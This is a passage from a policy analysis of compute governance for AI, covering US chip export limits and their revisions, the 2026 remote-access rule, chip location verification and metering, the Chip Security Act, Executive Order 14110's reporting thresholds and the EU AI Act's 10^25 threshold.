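The officials who wrote the rule were worried about data centres outside China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from the week of the rule, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

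The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Eighteen close partners had the easiest access. Most other countries received quotas that ran to the end of 2027, with a standard allowance of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) each, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. Officials had to predict how much computing power would still be harmless in 2027, but not how fast each chip would be, because faster chips would use up a TPP quota sooner.

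A second part of the rule restricted exports of model weights, the parameter values learned in training, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, which anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open model. The exemption for closed models would therefore have widened as stronger open models were released.

None of these numbers was ever tested in practice. The rule took effect on publication, but companies didn't have to comply until 15 May 2025. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule was abandoned because a new administration preferred a different policy, not because the quotas had become outdated in four months.

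The bureau issued a less prominent rule the same week to stop chip factories relying on customers' own descriptions of their orders. Factories had to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip, unless an approved designer certified otherwise or the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the figure would rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. This is one of the few limits in this field with increases written in from the start, but the drafting was careless, and read literally, the text provides no higher figure for exports in 2028. In November 2026, weeks before the first increase was due, the bureau changed the presumptions for some of the factories' customers.

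### How long the limits held

| Limit | Start | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 with links of 600 GB/s | 21 October 2022 | 13 months; the bureau replaced it after Nvidia released the A800 and H800 |
| TPP and performance density | 17 November 2023 | 17 months before the separate H20 requirement; still defines which chips need a licence |
| Bandwidth of the H20 | April 2025 | About three months before the government cleared H20 sales |
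| AI Diffusion quotas and weight control | January 2025; compliance due 15 May 2025 | Never enforced |
| Ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | 15 January 2026 | Still in force after ten months |

The number 4,800 has lasted longer than any other part of the AI chip limits, staying in place through every revision since 2022 while the metrics changed. Under the earlier supercomputer controls, the metric stayed the same but the number changed seven times in eight years because officials were trying to keep up with the market. The purpose of 4,800 was to hold China at a fixed level, so faster chips don't make it out of date. The AI chip limits failed because a seller could reduce the one or two properties that the bureau measured and still keep most of a chip's value.

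An advantage of narrow technical limits is that no one has to judge what the buyer intends to do with a chip. An exporter can compare the chip's datasheet with a published figure, and a laboratory can test the chip. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security defended focused controls as a way to restrict military uses while sparing civilian trade, and accepted that they would be more complicated than a ban on exports to a whole country. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

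The disadvantage of a published limit is that manufacturers can design chips to stay within it. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 requirement came 16 months later, under another administration. The delay may be partly because the bureau set no dates for revising its limits, although it promised in 2023 to keep reviewing figures that "over time may need to be reevaluated".

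The 2023 rule served its main purpose of limiting training well, even though Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with it. An H20 can do less than a sixth as many training calculations as an H100 in the same time. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, which became more valuable as companies spent more of their computing power on inference. The 2022 rule failed much more clearly, because the H800 complied with it while keeping all of the H100's speed in AI calculations and losing only part of the speed of its connections to other chips.

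The published limits also gave companies less certainty than one might expect. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet every figure in the regulations and still took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The 2026 policy offers even less certainty. A company can expect a refusal if its chip exceeds either ceiling, but if the chip is below both, the company knows only that officials will consider its application. This makes the limits harder to exploit but removes much of the appeal of a numerical rule.

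### Remote access and shipments in late 2026

These limits all applied to the chips themselves, but a Chinese company could also rent computing power from a data centre abroad. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned the bureau about this, and the bureau replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. That month it restricted exports of chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't state whether this included a customer who only rented the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how demand then shifted to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

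The bureau released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US companies that report on their shipments, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's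 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for the largest models. The limit should therefore make it hard to train a leading model on rented chips, but it may restrict inference less. The count covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a company could apparently rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be nearly useless for a single training run, but they could easily share inference work.

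The bureau now maintains that its 2023 wording always prohibited such rentals. Companies that read the rule differently may find that hard to accept, since the government took no action against the rentals for three years.

Direct sales to China increasingly depended on the Chinese government. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of H200s but had no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Nvidia restarted production in March. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had yet to deliver a chip. The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, and it reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities.

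Some chips reached China later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

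On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). She gave no reason, and Nvidia's sales forecast includes no further shipments. China had already largely refused deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University (cited in The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

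## Proposals to require security features in chips

An export licence specifies a chip's destination, but officials have little way of knowing where the chip is a year after the sale. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members of Congress want exporters to be able to trace the chips they sell, and some researchers want chips that also record how much computing they do.

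A rule requiring security features in chips can fix more in advance than an export limit does, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can't change the circuits of chips already running abroad, whereas it can revise an export limit in a few months.

### Location, metering and attestation

Most proposals involve location verification, which shows roughly where a chip is. It can work by measuring network delay:

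1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the server can calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

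Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal could travel only 750 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

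*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates them.

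Metering means counting the operations a chip performs. A regulator could use the count to check a developer's declared training compute, which is currently self-reported. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the cheapest and weakest basis for a meter. One alternative puts the meter in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Another spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that properly protected blocks would need more.

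A meter also fixes the metric in hardware. If its circuit counts operations without regard to bit length, a later change in the law wouldn't change what it counts. Someone would also have to add up the counts from every chip used in a run and exclude the chips' other work.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. Nvidia's H100 chip already supports a simple version. It carries keys that Nvidia fuses into it at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in software) when it starts, and issues a report that another processor can verify. Nvidia developed this for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. The report can show that a chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware, but not whether the chip is helping to train a model above a legal threshold. The H100's protected mode also didn't extend to jobs spread over several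 chips, which include all large training runs.

### How close these functions are to use

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. The ratings come from published work, not from tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
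|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by network delay in software, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Purpose-built metering, attestation of what a training run did, tamper-resistant location hardware, off-switches |
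| Speculative | A concept only | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval, limits inside chips on their links to other chips |

Nearly everything in the top row works without a new chip. Any compute threshold enforced in hardware would need metering, which is two rows further down. Ansari published the ratings in April 2026, and location software has moved up since then because Nvidia made a product generally available in May.

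No one has shown that these features would withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. A RAND report that Ansari cites found that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) The designers of the sealed enclosure expect that achieving high physical security could take several years.

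Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough against a company if cheating costs more than complying, and against a government if interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes the second approach to nuclear material. This seems a sensible standard for a treaty between countries that admit inspectors. It is less useful against smuggling, because inspectors would have to find the chips before they could examine them.

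### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that every controlled chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", so the mechanism no longer had to be part of the chip.

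The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It did not force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June the bill's lead House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets this timetable:

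| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations |
| One year | Commerce issues the final rule and imposes the requirement |
| Two years, then yearly for three more years | Commerce reviews whether the mechanisms need strengthening |
| Up to two years after each review | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms |

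If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, the duty would begin by late 2027. The last scheduled review would come in late 2031, and the specific power to require stronger mechanisms would expire two years later.

The June text of the bill requires each exported chip to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Commerce may accept regular inspections, statements from a US company that keeps control of the chips, network-delay checks, or any other method that gives "significant confidence". It may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. News reports often describe the bill more narrowly, as a tracking mandate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for instance, states that the bill would make chipmakers track their processors.

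The Act uses the export control list to define its coverage and contains no performance figure of its own. If the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the list's limits on total processing performance, the Act's coverage would change too. By contrast, Congress wrote a performance figure in MTOPS into the 1998 defence act.

The first requirement must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A better technique that appeared six months later, while officials were still drafting, would apparently have to wait for the first review. The text also states that it doesn't direct Commerce to require off-switches, or location features that need physical changes to the hardware, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them.

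The Secretary can waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips without such features are on the market. The Secretary must send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before using the waiver. The reports on supercomputers in the 2000s suggest that Congress should read this justification closely. The administrative cost is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version will need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031.

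The Senate put the Act into its version of the defence bill. In November, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep it there, while the Trump administration discussed the measure with lawmakers but didn't endorse it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott approved the Act's inclusion in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

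### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia objected mainly through its trade group. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had said since 2025 that the technology existed. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in that account and admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

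Another objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* points out that the US government and military use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in a tracking feature might be able to locate or even disable those chips. The June text addresses this by exempting chips in the United States and telling Commerce to prioritize cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. The exemption would help less if Nvidia shipped the same firmware everywhere.

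On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive appeared at a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This did much to undercut the claim that tracking was infeasible. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The system also uses network delay to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Customers can show the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security during an audit.

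Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a large trial but a small share of Nvidia's sales. About six times as many licensed H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has given no start date and disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The product shows that a willing customer can report where its chips are, but Congress is more worried about unwilling ones, and there is no public evidence yet of how well the software works with customers who don't cooperate.

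### Lead times and chips already sold

Engineers finalize a chip's circuits years before customers can buy it, so a law requiring new hardware features can affect only chips produced later. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the technology would take another 4 years to become widespread. On this estimate, if a metering law passed at the end of 2026, the first compliant chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

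Even then, the older chips would keep working. Suppose that the world's installed AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that no one retires a chip, and that every chip sold after a certain date has the required feature. The share without it is then:

share of older chips after *t* years = 1 ÷ 2.5^*t*

If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made before a security requirement takes effect will hold 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. Their share falls because the total grows, while their own capacity stays the same. Anyone who could train a given model on the older chips at the start still can, and better training methods let them do more with the same chips. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the older chips would still hold 44% after two years. All these figures would be lower if some of the older chips were retired.

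The calculation starts when the first compliant chips go on sale, which may be long after the law passes. At 2.5-fold growth a year, an 18-month delay lets the stock of chips without the feature grow to about 4 times its size at enactment, and a four-year delay lets it grow to about 39 times.

A security feature can also become less useful while chips containing it are still coming into use. The Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting a chip's links to under 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, which would have made large training clusters impractical. Since then, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can produce leading models, but the usefulness of a limit built into every chip would depend on the answer for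 as long as the chips remained in use.

Software avoids much of the delay, which makes the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline plausible. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But its cryptographic attestation works only on the newer two, so the evidence is weaker for Hopper chips. The Act's requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. It does not cover chips already abroad that stay with their owners, although Commerce would gain the power to check where those chips are.

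### Naming a mechanism or a result

The 2025 version of the Act would have required a specific mechanism, location verification, in exported chips. A chip without it could not have left the country, even if an inspector would count it every week at its destination, yet one with a poor location feature might have complied. The June 2026 version comes closer to requiring a result, that someone can find out whether the chip has been diverted. Officials can accept a new technique without going back to Congress, and a company that already guards its data centres well may need no new technology.

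The problem with the newer wording is that Commerce must decide what counts as "reliable". An inspection confirms a chip's location only on the day it takes place. A company's statement is only as reliable as its internal controls. A network check can run every hour but is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Exporters will tend to choose the cheapest method that Commerce accepts, so how strict the law is depends on a rule that officials may not finish until a year after Congress votes.

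Congress could have required a measurable result, such as exporters showing, within a week of a request, which country each chip is in for 99% of their chips. This standard would apply equally whether inspectors or software located the chips, and it would stay meaningful as the methods improved. The June text leaves any such figure to the Commerce Department.

A law that specifies a result can also define it too narrowly. The June text directs Commerce to study ways of detecting whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement itself covers only diversion. If a Chinese company illegally rented a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the exporter could still meet the requirement by showing exactly where the chip was.

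## The US reporting order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required American companies to tell the government if they planned very large training runs or owned very large computing clusters. It did not ban any model or require a licence to train one. The order dealt with what companies did with the chips they had, whereas export controls limit where chips can go and the Chip Security Act would help officials find out where they ended up.

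Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can support national defence. He therefore needed no vote in Congress, and gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

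### Temporary numbers

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), these are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer can't be sure that a model fits this description before training and testing it, so the order also gave figures that a company could check in advance:

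- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train a model of any kind
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI and networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)

Biden told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". All the figures in the order applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions, but Biden set no deadline, and the department never finished defining them.

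No known model had reached the general threshold in 2023, but the biological one was much lower. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^23 operations in about 29 days. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, the run would cost about $126,000, which a university could afford. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale reported training ESM3, a protein model, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the threshold.

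### How the cluster figure relates to the model figure

The cluster threshold makes most sense as an early warning, because it picks out machines that could train a model above the general threshold quickly:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long. At 40% utilisation, the same run takes 29 days.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so about 101,000 of them would reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. But the order didn't name a number format. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, which halves the number of chips to about 51,000. Nvidia also quotes speeds "with sparsity", which are double the ordinary ones and apply only if the chip can skip multiplications by zero in a fixed pattern. At the 8-bit speed with sparsity, about 25,000 chips would reach the threshold.

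In early September 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it was running a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. The cluster's theoretical maximum at 16 bits was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the order's reporting threshold, but at 8 bits it was nearly twice the threshold.

A smaller cluster can also train a model above 10^26 operations if it runs for long enough. The chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B amount to about 80 days on 16,000 chips. In 80 days at 40% utilisation, roughly 37,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, although at 16 bits they have little more than a third of the speed in the cluster definition. The developer would still have to report the model, but the government would get no early warning from a cluster report. Faster chips, by contrast, bring clusters with fewer chips under the rule. About 44,000 B200s are enough to reach the cluster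 threshold at 16 bits.

### Quarterly reports

The survey of January 2024 was a single request. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system, set out in the Federal Register (2024). Four times a year, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover four topics:

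- the company's training activities and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

After reporting something, a company would have to write in for the next seven quarters even if it had nothing new to say.

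The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours, which is very little for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
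| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |

The bureau gave no reason for the new networking figure. Nvidia's systems used network links of 200 Gbit/s for each A100 and 400 Gbit/s for each H100, so a threshold of 300 Gbit/s would separate the two generations. A cluster had to exceed both the speed and the networking figure to be reportable, so owners would also have a reason to stay just below the networking figure, as Nvidia had done with the links on the A800 and H800.

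Other changes made the thresholds clearer. The words "without sparsity" ruled out the rating method that gives a chip its highest score, and a note defined a multiply-accumulate step as two operations. The proposal still didn't name a number format, so the cluster threshold could mean either 51,000 or 101,000 H100s.

The proposal's wording for models was arguably less clear than the order's. The order covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a total, while the proposal covered a "training run" above that figure. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning some months later. The total is above the threshold, but each stage is below it. The bureau defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, so the developer could have argued that these were two processes.

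The schedule also left a gap in which a company could start and finish a run before having to report it. A company's April notice would list its plans up to mid-October. If it decided the day after filing to start a new run, it wouldn't have to mention the run until 15 July, and a cluster at the threshold could finish in 29 days. Companies usually plan such runs much further ahead, so the gap would have mattered mostly for a company that wanted to use it.

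### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Biden also wanted to know about foreigners who trained large models on rented American computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, combined his instructions with an order President Trump had issued on 19 January 2021. Trump had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers under false names.

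Under the proposal, a cloud company would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also have 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer protected the model's weights. Resellers abroad would report through the American company that supplied them. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater.

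The order also set an interim threshold for these models, which combined 10^26 operations with training on a cluster of the size described above. The bureau left numbers out of the proposed regulation and planned to publish the technical conditions separately. This would have let officials change a threshold without rewriting the customer checks. But cloud companies had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover.

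One of the bureau's examples shows how hard the duty could be to apply. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the model is below the limits at first. After training begins, "new insights about the model's capabilities" suggest that it will meet the conditions, so the company must report it. A company that does the training itself can manage this, but one that only rents out the machines may not know what the model can do, even though it can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

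A customer could also divide the work over time. It could perform 6 × 10^25 operations with one cloud company, save the model, and perform another 6 × 10^25 with a second. This requires no new method of distributed training, since developers already save their models regularly in case of a crash. Neither company would see a run above 10^26, and each might not know about the other. If both had reported smaller runs to the bureau, it could have added them up.

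Commenters objected for different reasons. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, found "fatal flaws" in the proposal and warned that it would harm users' privacy. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown's CSET supported the identity checks but wanted the bureau to delay monitoring AI training until allies adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who disliked the reports could rent chips from a company in another country. The proposal also didn't cover American companies' own foreign subsidiaries.

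AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the 2024 rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order behind the AI reports, though the identity checks were based on his own 2021 order. The bureau's remote access rule of November 2026 deals with part of the same problem more simply. It counts the computing power a customer rents, which the cloud company knows, regardless of what the customer trains. Its limit of 12 million TPP is less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order, which comes to 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits. But it covers only companies from China and other embargoed countries, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required reports on customers from anywhere abroad.

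### Training in more than one data centre

The order defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Its drafters evidently assumed that the chips in a training run have to be close together, which was already out of date. In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Google reported that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centres.

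Suppose a company has two data centres with 60,000 H100s each. At 16 bits, each data centre performs 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the threshold. If the company links them by fibre and trains one model on both, their combined capacity is 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold, but the company still has no cluster to report.

Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, that distributed training could let developers avoid parts of the order. The note slightly overstates this by suggesting that the 10^26 threshold applied only to models trained in a single large data centre. That limit did apply to the reports on foreign cloud customers, but an American developer had to report its own model above 10^26 wherever the chips were. A developer that split a run between sites would still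 have had to report the model, even though it could have avoided reporting the cluster.

The bureau dropped the reference to a single data centre in September 2024, as the drafters of California's Senate Bill 1047 had already done. The size of a cluster then depended only on the networking figure, which is a poor guide to whether two sites can train a model together. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 6,480 gigabits. Sending it from one site to the other takes 22 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange the whole model after each step, transfers take up most of the training time.

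Some newer methods let sites work separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, a link of 10 Gbit/s, a thirtieth of the proposed figure, would add 11 minutes to every 83 minutes of training. Harned cites Google's DiPaCo as an example of research on such methods. It is still unclear how well they work for the largest models. If they do work, a developer could train across sites whose links are too slow for them to count legally as one cluster. The proposed figure could also count too many sites as one cluster, because large data centres with the same owner often have links well above 300 Gbit/s, even if they never train a model together.

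A better definition might have counted all the chips a company could use for one training run, wherever they were. This would be harder for outsiders to check, but the order relied on companies' own reports anyway.

### Revocation and Grok-3

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized either proposal. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI later estimated that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold.

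Most of that training probably took place while the order was still in force. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 19 weeks to complete it, and 200,000 would need nearly ten. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the government knew about the run.

In September 2024 the bureau noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Five months later this was no longer true. Biden had intended the threshold to catch the next generation of models, which included Grok-3, so this didn't mean it had failed. A threshold above every existing model can also be useful from the start if companies have to report their plans, as they did under this order. Officials can learn about a new kind of model before it exists, and smaller developers have nothing to report.

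The order left almost no public evidence on whether models become dangerous at around 10^26 operations. Officials would have needed test results from models on both sides of that threshold, but the reporting duty covered only those above it. Requiring a simple notice and a few test results at a lower threshold, perhaps 10^25, would have let them compare the two groups. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six open models, each below 10^26, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat answers. The experiment shows that counting each model's training separately can miss what several models can do together. It doesn't show that small models can match those above 10^26, because GPT-4o was probably below that level too.

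The bureau's plans for revising the threshold also covered only increases. It expected more companies to reach 10^26 in the following years, and suggested that updates to the technical conditions might limit how many had to report. That would have meant raising the threshold as the largest models grew, much as earlier officials had done with MTOPS. The bureau didn't discuss lowering it as training methods improved.

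Because the 2023 order was an executive order, it took effect quickly and ended quickly. Companies received their survey within three months of Biden's signature, and Trump later cancelled the order without Congress. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could ask for the same reports again. Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier AI names no compute figure. Biden's temporary figure of 10^26 has lasted longer in the states, where legislators wrote it into law.

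## The EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the power to change it

The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure, in the AI Act, a law that no single official can revoke. The act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the number without a new law. More than two years after the act entered into force, the Commission had not done so, although national governments and outside experts had urged it to.

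### What the number decides

The heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can't calculate that in advance, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities.

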